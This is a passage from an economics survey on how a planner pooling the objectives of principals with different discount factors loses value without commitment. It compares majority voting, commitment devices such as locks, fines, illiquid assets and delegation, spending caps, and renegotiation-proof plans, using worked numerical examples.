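The pooled figure is a weighted average of the two principals' figures. The patient principal gets five-sixths of the weight because its discount factors sum to 10, while the impatient principal's sum to 2. The planner's 10.4% loss therefore mostly reflects the patient principal's loss. The impatient principal is better off when the planner can't commit, because both plans draw the same amount at date 0 and the uncommitted plan then draws more at each of the next eight dates.

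The loss depends heavily on the weights. If they are proportional to the shares the principals would spend alone, the patient principal gets a weight of one-sixth and the impatient one five-sixths. The uncommitted planner then draws 30% of the remaining stock at every date, leaving less than 3% after ten draws. The pooled loss rises to 33%, with the patient principal losing 61% and the impatient one gaining 15%.

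### A plan that both would prefer

The uncommitted path favours the impatient principal, which might only be a problem with the choice of weights. It is also wasteful, because some committed plans give both principals more.

A committed plan with a weight of 0.32 on the patient principal and 0.68 on the impatient one has draws proportional to 0.32 × 0.9^t + 0.68 × 0.5^t.

| Date | No commitment | Committed, equal weights | Committed, weight 0.32 on the patient principal |
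| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 | 0.2193 |
| 1 | 0.1389 | 0.1167 | 0.1377 |
| 2 | 0.1157 | 0.0883 | 0.0941 |
| 4 | 0.0804 | 0.0599 | 0.0554 |
| 10 | 0.0269 | 0.0291 | 0.0246 |
| 20 | 0.0043 | 0.0101 | 0.0085 |
| 30 | 0.0007 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 |

To the patient principal, this committed plan is worth as much as a 10.5% increase in consumption at every date on the uncommitted path. To the impatient principal, it is worth as much as a 6.9% increase. The plan draws more than the uncommitted path at date 0, less at dates 1 to 11, and more from date 12 on. Both principals gain because the impatient one cares mostly about the start, while the patient one cares far more than the impatient one about the distant future. The uncommitted planner cannot carry out this plan because its successors would spend early whatever it set aside for the distant future.

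Any weight on the patient principal between about 0.19 and 0.38 yields a committed plan that both prefer to the uncommitted path. At 0.30 the gains are almost equal, at roughly 9.4% each. A planner that committed to that plan could give up about 8.6% of the stock at the outset and still leave neither principal worse off than without commitment. That 8.6% is pure waste, whatever one thinks of the equal weights. (The committed plan with equal weights lies outside the range, which is why the impatient principal dislikes it.)

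Changing the weights without committing does not help. A planner that reset the weight to 0.32 at every date would draw 21.9% of the remaining stock each time and never reach the tapering plan in the table.

Under divided consumption the waste is much larger. The uncommitted planner gives both principals identical streams, although one prefers to spend slowly and the other quickly. Compared with the committed plan, the patient principal loses 50%, the impatient one gains 67%, and the pooled loss is 39%. If each principal instead had a private portion to spend at their preferred pace, the patient one would need 41.7% of the stock to do as well as on the uncommitted path, and the impatient one 27.8%. The other 30.5% would be left over.

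### Would a vote do better?

An uncommitted planner that maximizes the pooled objective does badly by that objective, so another way of deciding might do better. Millner and Heal test majority voting in a model where successive committees run down a shared asset. At each moment, members nominate levels of current consumption, expecting later committees to vote too, and the committee adopts the level that wins every pairwise vote.

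Two principals cannot form a majority against each other, so this version of the stock example adds a third, with a discount factor of 0.85. If later committees draw a constant share of the stock, a member with discount factor δ maximizes ln c + δ/(1 − δ) × ln(S − c), and so votes to draw a share of 1 − δ. The three members want 10%, 15% and 50%, and 15% wins. The next committee faces the same vote and also chooses 15%. The group therefore follows the plan of its median member, who is time-consistent, so it never reverses the plan.

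Jackson and Yariv showed that voting over whole consumption streams generally produces cycles. Millner and Heal avoid this because members vote only on how much to consume now, and each member likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite.

When the three members have equal weights, the uncommitted pooled planner in this example draws 16.1% at every date. The constant share that maximizes the pooled objective is 12.6%. A vote selects the median member's 15%, which lies between the two. Under the pooled objective, the vote's outcome is worth 1.9% more consumption at every date than the planner's path.

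Millner and Heal's general condition has this form. Let ρ̂ be the discount rate of the single person whose plan the pooled committees end up following, and ρ* the rate of the single person whose plan those committees would most like everyone to follow. If η is at least 1, ρ* is the lower rate. Voting beats the pooled committees by the pooled measure itself if the median rate ρ_m lies between the two. This is sufficient but not necessary, because a median somewhat below ρ* can still do better than ρ̂. Under logarithmic utility they also have an exact condition, which is

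(ρ*/ρ_m) × ln(ρ̂/ρ_m) < ρ̂/ρ_m − 1.

The original pair shows how far below ρ* the decision-maker's rate can be. If the patient principal alone chose every draw, it would use 10% of the stock each time, less than the pooled planner's preferred constant share of 11.5%. Under the pooled objective with equal weights, this is still worth 8.2% more than the uncommitted path, though the patient principal gets 20% more and the impatient one 35% less. A planner trying to serve both principals can therefore do worse, by the pooled objective, than one that ignores the impatient principal. This is a reason to doubt the objective as well as the planner, since it gives the patient principal's long future five times the total weight of the impatient principal's short one.

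Millner and Heal prove that, whatever the weights in the pooled objective, a majority of members prefer the voting outcome to the pooled committees' path, so a majority vote between the two methods would favor voting. The pooled path coincides with some single person's best plan, so it lies on the same scale as the members' own best plans. The voting outcome is the median member's plan, which beats every other plan on that scale in a pairwise vote.

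### What economists' own discount rates imply

Whether voting also wins by the pooled measure depends on how members' discount rates are spread. Millner and Heal use weights proportional to the rates, as in the 30% example above. Under logarithmic utility, ρ* is then the plain harmonic mean of the rates and ρ̂ their ordinary average, so voting wins if the median lies between them. In practice, this nearly always holds when the average exceeds the median, as it does when a few members are far more impatient than the rest. Those few members raise the average, and hence the pooled committees' spending, without moving the median.

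Millner and Heal use data from *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), a survey of economists who had published on social discounting. One question was at what rate governments should discount future wellbeing simply because it comes later. In the 180 answers that Millner and Heal use, the median is 0.53% a year and the mean is 1.15%, while Drupp and colleagues report 0.5% and 1.1%. The median is well below the mean, and voting wins for every return r on the asset when utility is logarithmic.

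These data barely test the lower half of the condition, that the median is above the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is about 0.00001%, because very low rates dominate a harmonic mean and the most common answer in the survey was zero. The model assumes positive rates, which excludes members with a rate of exactly zero, who would give an endless future infinite weight. The upper half, that the median is below the average, is less sensitive to how one treats the zero answers.

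For η above 1, Millner and Heal compare the two methods numerically. They convert each method's pooled value into the constant stream of consumption that would be equally good. For these utility functions, this gives the same percentages as the consumption-equivalent loss. If the asset's return r is below about 2% a year, voting brings very large gains for all values of η above 1. As r rises, the advantage shrinks, and eventually the pooled committees do better. Millner and Heal find this pattern hard to explain intuitively, since r changes both paths and the way the committees value them. They conclude that voting would probably do better in practice, and that a vote might settle on a rate of about 0.5%.

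### With commitment the case for voting disappears

In their earlier working paper, Millner and Heal make the same comparison for consumption that is divided among the members. The group can vote only on total spending, and each member receives a fixed share of it. If the group can commit and knows everyone's discount rate, every member strictly prefers the efficient committed plan to the vote, for any set of weights. This is a stronger result than a higher pooled value, which could still leave some members better off with the vote.

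Even if members can misstate their discount rates, no one prefers voting to the committed plan, although the median member is now indifferent. Under logarithmic utility, for example, the committed plan has to give each member an equal share of the asset to spend at their own pace, so that no one has a reason to lie. Voting also gives each member an equal share, but everyone has to spend it at the median member's pace, which the median member would have chosen anyway.

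Without commitment, the ranking often reverses. Under logarithmic utility and weights proportional to the discount rates, a majority prefers voting exactly when the average rate exceeds the median. The pooled planner favours impatient members both by giving them larger portions and by spending the total at the average rate. If the rates are spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, which implies a long upper tail, voting also gives the higher pooled value.

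If the planner does not know the members' discount rates, it has to give everyone equal portions, which removes the bias in the portions. A majority still always prefers voting. However, with logarithmic utility and the same weights for judging the outcome, the pooled planner always achieves the higher pooled value. For η above 1, voting again does better at many plausible parameter values.

In the survey data with known discount rates, voting loses less value than the pooled planner, relative to the committed plan, at every combination of η and r that Millner and Heal try. Both methods come closer to the committed plan as r rises. A high return therefore does not reverse the ranking in the divided case with known rates, although it does when the asset is shared.

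### Whose date counts?

All these losses are measured by the pooled objective at date 0. Behavioural economists usually do the same for individuals who change their minds, and critics reply that this is unfair to the person's later selves. Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, find that when a problem has enough decision dates, every later self would also prefer the initial plan to what actually happens, so it makes no difference which self's objective is used. Three dates are enough in some applications. The published version, *Commitment and welfare* (2019), finds the same for several standard examples, including eating a cake, which is the same as the stock problem.

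In the pooled-stock example, the planner at every date prefers the committed plan. At date 1, the planner values the remainder of the uncommitted path 10.0% less than the remainder of the committed plan. At date 10 the gap is 49%, mostly because the uncommitted path has left much less stock. The later planner has also enjoyed larger earlier draws on the uncommitted path, and Caliendo and Findley allow for a range of ways in which people may value their own past. Even a planner that counted all past draws at full, undiscounted value would still prefer the committed plan at every date.

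The principals do not share this unanimity among planners. When one person plans alone, the only parties are that person's selves at different dates. In the pooled case, each date's planner is the same two principals averaged in the same way, so the planners can agree while the principals disagree. The impatient principal prefers the uncommitted path at date 0, and still prefers what remains of it at date 1. Agreement among all the planners is therefore weaker evidence of a loss than the existence of a plan that both principals would choose over the uncommitted path at date 0, such as the one with a weight of 0.30.

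Luttmer and Mariotti (2005), in *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, study an economy with three dates in which consumers whose preferences change over time trade a single good. An allocation is efficient at date t if no other feasible allocation is better for someone and worse for nobody, by the preferences consumers hold at date t. They also define a constrained kind of efficiency called renegotiation-proofness. The renegotiation-proof allocations are the best, by the first date's preferences, among those that are still efficient at the second date.

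If all consumers have the same discount factors, the two standards select the same allocations, even though each consumer is time-inconsistent. If consumers differ, the standards select the same allocations only if the ratio δ_2/δ_1² is the same for everyone, where δ_1 is a consumer's discount factor for a delay of one period and δ_2 is the factor for two. The ratio is 1 for a time-consistent person, and how far it is above or below 1 measures the inconsistency.

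The patient and impatient principals both have a ratio of 1, since 0.81 = 0.9² and 0.25 = 0.5². Every plan that is efficient for them at date 0 therefore remains efficient later, so all of the waste in the uncommitted path is also waste by the constrained standard. If only one principal were present-biased, some plans that were efficient at date 0 would be inefficient at date 1, when both principals could gain by changing them. The loss measured by the date-0 standard would then include some value that an agreement could secure only if it prevented the parties from rewriting it by mutual consent.

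Removing the planner does not guarantee efficiency either. When Luttmer and Mariotti's consumers trade one-period bonds at each date, the outcome is efficient by the first date's preferences, except in special cases, only if utility has a form, such as logarithmic, that makes consumption a linear function of wealth. A consumer who expects to misspend tomorrow values savings according to the fraction that tomorrow's self will consume immediately. If that fraction differs between consumers, they trade off today against tomorrow at different rates and miss mutually beneficial trades. Different discount factors are enough to cause this even when both consumers have logarithmic utility, as when one is time-consistent and the other is not.

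Markets can also leave people better off than bargaining does. Luttmer and Mariotti cite a production economy, analysed by Per Krusell, Burhanettin Kuruşçu and Anthony Smith, in which all consumers are identical and present-biased. The competitive outcome can be better for these consumers than any renegotiation-proof allocation, judged by their preferences at the first date. Trading in markets gives them a form of commitment that they would lose if they could renegotiate efficiently at every date.

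## How can a planner bind itself, and what does binding cost?

A commitment device removes a planner's later options or makes them less attractive, to keep the planner to an earlier plan. A weak device may be enough. In the growing-prize example, a sophisticated planner takes the prize of 1 at date 0 instead of waiting for 2.744 at date 3, because it knows it would take the prize at date 2. At that point the prize is worth 1.96 and waiting another period is worth 1.921, only 0.039 less.

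Closing only date 2 solves the problem. At date 1, the planner then compares 1.4 with 0.53 × 2.744 = 1.454 and waits. At date 0, it compares 1 with 1.172 and also waits.

### Locks, fines, slow assets and delegates

The best-known way to remove an option is the one Odysseus used with the Sirens, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and to resist his later attempts to get free. This would have failed if the crew had obeyed his later orders to release him. Similarly, a planner that locks in its date 2 choice in advance needs an enforcer it cannot overrule when date 2 comes.

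A fine leaves the option open but makes it unattractive. In the prize example, a fine of 0.04 on each principal for taking the prize at date 2 is enough, because 1.92 is less than 1.921. The planner never pays it. Laibson (2018) gives the example of a writer who promises three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft is not finished by Friday night. When objectives are pooled, the fine has to go to someone outside the group, because if one principal paid it to the other, the equally weighted sum would not change and the planner would take the prize anyway.

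A planner can bind its successors by holding part of the stock in assets that are hard to sell. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) describe a saver who splits wealth between a liquid asset and one that pays out only at the last date, a structure they trace to David Laibson's 1997 work. With the stock that has to last three dates, the planner at date 0 wants to draw 0.448, 0.314 and 0.238, but its successor at date 1 would draw 0.324 instead of 0.314. If the planner puts 0.238 into an account that opens at date 2, the successor can reach only 0.314 and draws all of it.

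A locked savings account does not bind a successor who can borrow against it. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) models this problem for a whole economy. Voters with self-control problems lock their savings away, then support a government that borrows to give them the money early. The voters respond by rebalancing their savings, which creates demand for still more public debt, and the debt ends up large and wasteful.

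A planner can also hand the decision to someone with different preferences. The patient principal, for example, would always wait for the growing prize. To manage the stock, the planner could appoint someone with a discount factor of about 0.885, who would draw 11.5% of it at every date. The loss from lack of commitment would then fall from 10.4% to 1.9%.

Each later planner would lose by dismissing this delegate for good, since its successors would then draw a sixth for ever. But each would gain by suspending the delegate for one date, drawing a sixth, and then reinstating the delegate. The appointment therefore needs more protection against brief suspensions than against permanent dismissal.

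### Keeping a plan because one adopted it

Those devices change what the later planner can do or what it gains. Some philosophers, including Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, argue that a rational agent often doesn't need them, because having adopted a plan can itself make it rational to keep the plan. A resolute planner in this sense turns down 1.96 at date 2, although taking it would score 0.039 higher on its pooled objective at that date.

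McClennen and Gauthier hold that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that best serves its concerns, which may not be to choose the best action at each moment. In the prize example, a planner that always picks the best action gets 1.00, while a resolute planner gets 1.172.

The standard objection uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money arrives before you have to drink, and by then drinking would only make you ill, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to do it. McClennen and Gauthier accept that you should drink if you did well to adopt the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find this completely counter-intuitive.

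The planner at date 2 is in much the same position. Its predecessors waited because they expected it to wait, so it already has the benefit of its reputation, and waiting longer would only make it worse off by its current standard.

Bratman's version instead judges a choice by how the agent will see it when the plan ends. A planner that took 1.96 at date 2 will see at date 3 that it could have had 2.744, and will regret its choice. Someone who takes the million without drinking the toxin has nothing to regret. On this test, the planner has a reason to wait for the prize even if nobody has a reason to drink the toxin.

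In later work, Bratman moved towards the view that a plan puts rational pressure on an agent to change its preferences rather than act against them. A pooled planner can change its preferences by carrying its weights forward instead of resetting them. At date 2 the patient principal then has 76% of the weight and waiting is worth 2.21 against 1.96, so the planner waits without acting against its objective.

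Resolve can also be useful when it is uncertain. The planner at date 1 will wait if it thinks there is at least a 34% chance that its successor will hold out at date 2. If it thinks the chance is lower, it takes the 1.4, and the planner at date 0, foreseeing this, takes the 1.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolve is as central as this suggests. Someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo need not stop at a time fixed in advance, as long as they stop early enough. Their point fits the stock example fairly well, because no single draw decides how much is left at date 20 and many patterns of restraint would work. It fits the growing prize badly, because the outcome there depends on one choice at date 2.

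### What would a planner pay?

The sophisticated planner gets 1.172 from the growing prize if it is bound and 1.00 if it is not. It would therefore accept a binding device even if both principals had to give up as much as 0.17 of immediate benefit for it. The naive planner would give up nothing for the device because it expects to wait until date 3 anyway, although it will in fact take the prize at date 2 and get 1.039.

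The amount a planner would pay is a poor guide to how much it needs the device:

| Example | Gain from binding a sophisticated planner | Gain from binding a naive planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing prize, dates 0 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Growing repair cost, deadline at date 4 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Stock to use up | 10.4% of the stock | 10.4% of the stock |

The naive planner would pay nothing in any of these cases, including the repair, where it has the most to gain.

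The pooled figure of 0.17 also doesn't show that the principals disagree about binding. The patient principal gains from it, while the impatient one would give up as much as 0.66 to keep the planner unbound.

Commitment is worth much less when the planner can make small adjustments. In Laibson's example, a person chooses an effort e that has a disutility of e²/2 now and a benefit of e later. Someone without present bias chooses an effort of 1. Someone who weights later benefits by a fraction β knows that they will choose only β unless they commit. If the effort is due at date 1 and the benefit arrives at date 2, the pooled planner plans an effort of 0.757 at date 0 but makes one of 0.7 at date 1. This loses 0.6% of the value under the date-0 pooled objective, so almost any fee for a commitment device would be too high.

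Evidence on what people pay for commitment comes from individuals, not from planners who pool several people's objectives. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, take the popularity of commitment devices as a sign that some people know they are inconsistent and want to be bound. An experiment by Carrera, Royer and colleagues, reported in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, weakens that inference. They offered contracts for gym attendance to 1,248 people. Many signed up and exercised more, but their decisions to sign up partly reflected noise and mistaken beliefs.

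People also choose devices that are too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John offered low-income clients a savings account in which they set both their own instalment plan and the penalty for defaulting. Bank savings rose a good deal on average, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low. A planner facing the growing prize can make the same mistake. Suppose it underestimates its temptation and sets the fine for date 2 at 0.03. At date 2, taking the prize and paying the fine is worth 1.93, which is still more than the 1.921 from waiting, so it takes the prize. Valued from date 0, this is worth 0.53 × 1.93 = 1.02, barely more than the 1.00 it would get with no fine and well short of the 1.172 it expected.

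If people undervalue commitment, sellers have little reason to advertise it. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) describes such a puzzle, in which private institutions such as employers use many forcing mechanisms that help people with self-control but do not market them as such. People become bound by joining an organization that limits their freedom.

### The cost of being too tightly bound

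A lock also prevents the planner from responding to events. Suppose there is a chance q that the growing prize disappears just after date 0. A planner bound to wait gets 1.172 × (1 − q) on average, and an unbound sophisticated planner gets 1.00. Binding is better on average only if q is below about 14.7%.

Binding does less harm if the planner learns of bad news in time and can still act on it. Suppose instead that the planner learns at date 1 whether the prize will disappear after that date. If it has locked only its date 2 choice, it can take the 1.4 when the news is bad, and it will still wait when the news is good because it prefers to. Binding is then worthwhile as long as the chance of bad news is below about 90%.

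A fine can be better than a lock for similar reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an urgent need makes the prize worth 2.94 at date 2, and only the planner at that date can see whether the need is real. If a lock closes date 2, the planner gets 1.172 whatever happens. With a fine of 0.04, the planner waits in ordinary times, and in an emergency it takes the prize and pays the fine. This is worth 1.208 on average.

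Amador and colleagues study how best to strike this balance. Their agent divides a budget between consumption now, c, and savings, k, after learning how strong its current need, θ, is. Before learning θ, the agent wants to maximize the average of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are its utilities from consumption and savings. When it chooses, it maximizes θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1, so it saves too little. Nobody else can observe θ, so a contract cannot simply state the right savings for each need. The earlier self can only decide which combinations of c and k to leave available.

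The earlier self would leave a single option if it had no uncertainty about θ, and would leave every option if there were no temptation. When both are present, Amador and colleagues find that the best device of this kind is often a minimum-savings rule, which sets a floor on saving and lets the agent choose freely above it.

The pooled planner's choice between dates 1 and 2 has this form. The planner at date 0 weights date 2 at 0.53/0.7 = 0.757 times date 1, while the planner at date 1 weights it at only 0.7 times, so β is 0.7/0.757, or about 0.925. Suppose the need θ at date 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. If nothing binds it, the planner at date 1 saves 41% of its stock when the need is average and 32% when it is greatest.

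Even if the planner at date 0 knew that the need was at its greatest, it would want to save 33.5%, so there is no reason to allow saving less. The best floor on saving is 35.2%. It binds about a fifth of the time, whenever θ is above 1.29, and equals what the planner at date 0 would choose for the average need in those cases.

The floor helps little here, because the pooled planner is only mildly biased over a single period. Compared with the ideal response to each need, complete freedom loses the equivalent of less than 0.1% of consumption, and the floor recovers about a sixth of that. A fixed plan that ignores the need loses 1.1%, and it beats complete freedom only if the need varies by less than about 14% either side of its average. Over the whole life of the stock, complete freedom loses far more, because every later planner overspends as well.

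The condition for a floor to be the best device concerns how the needs are distributed. Let F(θ) be the probability that the need is at most θ, and f(θ) the density. The sum

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must not decrease as θ rises towards the level at which the floor begins to bind. This holds for any density that never falls, and for nearly all distributions when β is close to 1. In the pooled example, it would fail only if the density fell by more than about 14% for each 1% increase in θ.

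If the condition fails, no minimum-savings rule is optimal, because the earlier self can do better by also ruling out a range of savings levels above the floor. Agents who would have chosen a level in that range must move to one end of it. Where the density falls steeply, enough of them move to the higher end to make the restriction worthwhile.

The result extends to any finite number of periods if the needs at different dates are independent. In that case, an illiquid asset of the kind Laibson studied can be the best possible commitment device. The best floor rises as the temptation grows stronger.

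Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected two of the paper's results, but not the theorem about the floor. Amador and colleagues had claimed that with two possible needs the best device never wastes resources, and that those with the greatest needs always use their full budget. Ambrus and Egorov show that deliberate waste, such as a fine that is sometimes paid, can be part of the best device in both settings.

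### Caps on governments

Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that learns how valuable public services are but always wants to spend more on them than citizens do. The minimum on savings becomes a cap on spending, and under the same condition that cap is enough as a constitutional rule.

In 2014, Halac and Yared studied the case in which the shocks that justify spending persist from one period to the next. The many-period result relies on those shocks being independent. If a costly year makes another one likely, today's spending is evidence about tomorrow's need, and designing the rule for each year separately is no longer enough. Their *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (2015) treats deficit limits as the same trade-off for governments in a world economy.

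Amador and colleagues measure a government's bias relative to the welfare of its citizens, who agree with one another. The pooled planner instead serves two principals who disagree, so a cap on early spending transfers influence from the impatient principal to the patient one.

### Groups that vote on their own restraints

In *Collective Self-Control*, Lizzeri and Yariv (2017) study a population of time-inconsistent people who can pay to restrain their later selves. The group may vote on the restraints, on when to consume, on both, or on neither. Welfare is highest when the group votes on both or neither. An earlier version, *Collective Self Control*, adds that the better of these two options depends on how time inconsistency is distributed across the population.

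Mixed arrangements, in which the group votes on only consumption or only commitment, do worse. If the group votes on consumption but leaves commitment to individuals, nobody commits, probably because a private restraint cannot change what the majority will later decide to consume. If the group votes only on commitment, it chooses some, but a more moderate amount than when it also votes on consumption. People who want more commitment than others under one arrangement can want less than others under another.

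Unlike these voters, the two principals are consistent as individuals, which changes what a vote can achieve. Suppose a third principal with a discount factor of 0.85 joins them to decide about the growing prize. This principal and the patient one both prefer waiting at every date, since 0.85 × 1.4 = 1.19, which exceeds 1. The majority therefore waits until date 3 without a commitment device. The group needs one only if it pools its objectives instead of voting.

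### A planner tempted by the majority

A planner might seek commitment to protect itself from the people it serves. Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka (2023), in *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner*, model a planner that adopts a view about what is best but feels drawn to the opinion of those who disagree, perhaps because it fears a backlash. It can resist, but resisting is costly. It judges a set of options, or menu, by the value of

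u + δW − κ(v_max − v)

for the option it will choose. Here u is the option's immediate value by the planner's own standards, W is the value of the menu that it leaves for the next date, and δ is the planner's discount factor. The temptation value v measures how much the option appeals to the others, v_max is the most tempting value on the menu, and κ is the strength of the temptation. A tempting option lowers the value of the menu even if the planner never takes it.

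Some people seem to feel the cost of resisting temptation. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects were given a tedious task and tempted with a story to read. Between a quarter and a third of them preferred not to have the story available, although they expected to resist it.

Hayashi and colleagues require the planner to respect unanimous preferences between fixed streams, never to be tempted by an option everyone likes less, and to be tempted whenever all but one person disagree with its view. If people's discount factors all differ, the planner's own standards must then match those of one person, whom they call the commitment dictator. This follows from Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because the planner is time-consistent and its standards do not change with the date. Other people's preferences affect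 the planner only through temptation.

Suppose the patient principal is the dictator, the planner has one unit to divide between the two principals at every date, and utility is logarithmic. If the temptation is as strong as the planner's own view, the planner gives each principal half at every date. This is inefficient, because both would gain if the impatient principal received more early on and the patient one more later. But a planner that could bind itself in advance would give everything to the patient principal, because binding removes the temptation, which is the impatient principal's only influence.

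A planner that dislikes temptation also saves less when people share a productive stock of capital, because a larger stock means a more tempting menu tomorrow. In the long run, capital and everyone's consumption are lower than under a planner that has the same discount factor but simply adds up everyone's utility at each date. Consumption can be higher early on, so neither path is necessarily better for everyone.

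If the principals instead tell the planner how many options to keep open, their agreement can be misleading, as Hayashi and colleagues show. Suppose one principal's favourite is option A, the other's is option B, and each likes option C less than their own favourite. Both prefer a menu of A and B to being bound to C, but each believes their own favourite will be chosen, and one of them must be wrong. Under some mild further conditions, a planner that always follows such agreements has to rank menus exactly as one person would.

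## Will the principals let the committed plan stand?

Locks and fines hold a planner to its plan whether or not anyone later wants it changed. If changing the plan requires the consent of everyone it serves, the principals may be able to protect it without such devices.

Hayashi and colleagues examine this question in a simple setting where two principals divide consumption. One unit of a good arrives in each period and cannot be stored, so the planner decides only how to split it. Both principals have logarithmic utility, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, the plan that is best at date 0 gives the patient principal the share 0.9^t/(0.9^t + 0.5^t) at date t. A planner that resets the weights to equal at every date always gives each principal half.

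| Date | Patient principal, first plan | Impatient principal, first plan | Each principal, weights reset at every date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 4 | 91% | 9% | 50% |

At date 1 the planner could make a new plan, starting again from 50%, and keep to that one. Or it could go on resetting, so that the split stays equal for good. Measured in consumption, and compared with carrying on with the first plan, the effects from date 1 onward are:

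| Change at date 1 | Patient principal | Impatient principal | Pooled objective at date 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One new plan, then kept | −5.8% | +49% | +1.7% |
| Equal shares at every date | −45% | +122% | −31% |

The patient principal objects to both changes and the impatient one welcomes both. The planner wants the single new plan, which is a gain of 1.7% by the planner's own objective. A naive planner expects that gain but ends up with the 31% loss, because it makes another new plan at date 2.

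### Why no change suits everyone

Heal and Millner prove that if a group agrees at the start on an efficient plan, it can never later agree to replace it with one that makes someone better off and no one worse off. The plan is therefore renegotiation-proof, although it is not time-consistent for a planner that resets its weights.

Suppose that such a replacement existed at some later date τ. At date 0, the planner could have chosen to follow the original plan until τ and the replacement from then on, since this combined plan uses only what was available. Until τ, it gives every principal exactly what the original gives. Any gain to principal i after τ is multiplied by δ_i^τ when valued at date 0, which makes it smaller but still positive. The combined plan would therefore have been better for someone at date 0 and worse for no one, so the original plan would not have been efficient.

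This argument does not depend on the planner's weights. Resetting them changes how the planner trades one principal's gain against the other's loss, but it cannot create a change without a loser. In the example, both principals would give up a little consumption at date 1 for 1.32 times as much at date 2. Because they share the same rate, no swap between those dates helps them both. Under equal shares, the patient principal would give up a unit at date 1 for anything above 1.11 units at date 2, and the impatient one would give as much as 2 units for it. Both would therefore agree to change the equal split, so it is not renegotiation-proof.

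Heal and Millner use memory to explain how renegotiation-proofness differs from time consistency. Time consistency doesn't depend on what anyone was promised. Under renegotiation-proofness, the principals remember the original agreement and compare every proposal with it, so those who would lose from a proposal refuse it.

This is a weak test of a plan's merits, because every efficient plan passes it, including one that gives the patient principal 99% of the good from the first date. The test also assumes that the group agreed at the start. With equal weights, the impatient principal might not have agreed, because at date 0 it values the first plan at 33% less than equal shares forever.

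### What the veto depends on

The result describes what the principals would agree to, so it doesn't rule out changes by a planner that can act without their agreement. In the example, a planner with the authority to reset the weights will do so at date 1, over the patient principal's objection. The plan then survives only if the principals or some device can stop the planner.

A majority rule also removes the veto. Suppose the third principal from the voting example, with a discount factor of 0.85, joins the other two, and all three have equal weights, so each starts with a third. By date 3 the shares are 50% for the most patient principal, 42% for the middle one and 8.5% for the impatient one. Suppose also that at each date the three vote on whether to restart the plan from equal shares, each time expecting the new plan to last.

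The impatient principal always votes to restart. The middle principal votes against restarting at dates 1 and 2, because its share is still rising, but narrowly favours it at date 3, which gives a majority for overturning the plan. A restart would immediately cut the middle principal's share to a third, but under the old plan that share is about to begin a long decline, to 36% by date 10 and towards zero after that. Hayashi and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection from the less patient majority once enough time has passed.

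Someone also has to remember the agreement, which matters most when one principal has accepted less early in return for more later. In the example of the two principals, with a weight of 0.3 on the patient one, the plan gives the patient principal 30% at date 0, then 44%, 58% and 71%. At date 0 both prefer this to equal shares, the patient principal by 50% and the impatient one by 4.6%. If no record survives and a planner applies the same weights afresh at every date, the patient principal always gets 30%, which is 40% less than under equal shares. If it foresaw this, it would refuse the bargain at date 0, and both would lose the gains from the plan.

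The proof also assumes that the principals stay the same throughout. Suppose that by date 2 an heir has replaced each principal in the equal-weights plan, and the heirs' discount factors are swapped. The patient principal's heir has a factor of 0.5 and is due 76% at date 2 and 85% at date 3. The impatient principal's heir has a factor of 0.9 and is due 24% and 15%. Both heirs would be better off if the second gave up 0.05 units at date 2 and got 0.05 back at date 3, so they would both agree to change the plan. The original impatient principal would have refused this trade.

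The problem is harder when newcomers do not replace anyone. The old plan gives them nothing, and anything they receive must come from someone who can veto the change. A unanimity rule among the original principals therefore keeps the plan in force and the newcomers excluded. If the newcomers have authority of their own, as the later generations do in Millner and Heal's story of the oil-rich nation, they can disregard the plan.

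Finally, the proof depends on nothing unforeseen happening, so that any change possible at date τ was already possible at date 0. If an unexpected second unit arrives at date 3 and the plan doesn't mention it, the principals can both gain by sharing it.

### Is having agreed a reason to keep the agreement?

A principal with a veto can enforce a plan, but whether the plan should be kept is a separate question. Hayashi (2015), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, raises it with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each begins the summer with two units of food. The ant eats one and stores one, and the grasshopper eats both, so one unit is left in winter.

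If we split that unit equally, then to be consistent we must also have judged in summer that the ant should get one unit and then a half, and the grasshopper two and then a half. Hayashi considers this unfair from any initial standpoint. If we give the ant everything because both accepted that outcome in summer, he thinks the reason is too weak: "Grasshopper, you should die. Why? Because we decided that before." Someone judging in winter should be able to defend the outcome then. He compares this to a judge hearing a claim for breach of contract, who looks back at what the parties could have agreed but has to reach an independent decision.

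Hayashi keeps consistency but objects that it is too easy to satisfy on its own. Someone with a cake might want a double portion today and equal portions on every later day, and from tomorrow on still want equal portions. This person never overturns a plan, but treats the first day as special for no reason. Hayashi therefore adds a second requirement, that the form of the judgment must be the same at every date, though the weights may change with history.

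For people with different discount factors, he shows that this requirement and standard axioms leave two families of rules. In the first, the planner adds up the principals' objectives and carries the weights forward, as Millner and Heal's time-consistent planner does. This planner keeps the plan because of its own judgment at date 1, not merely because its predecessor chose it.

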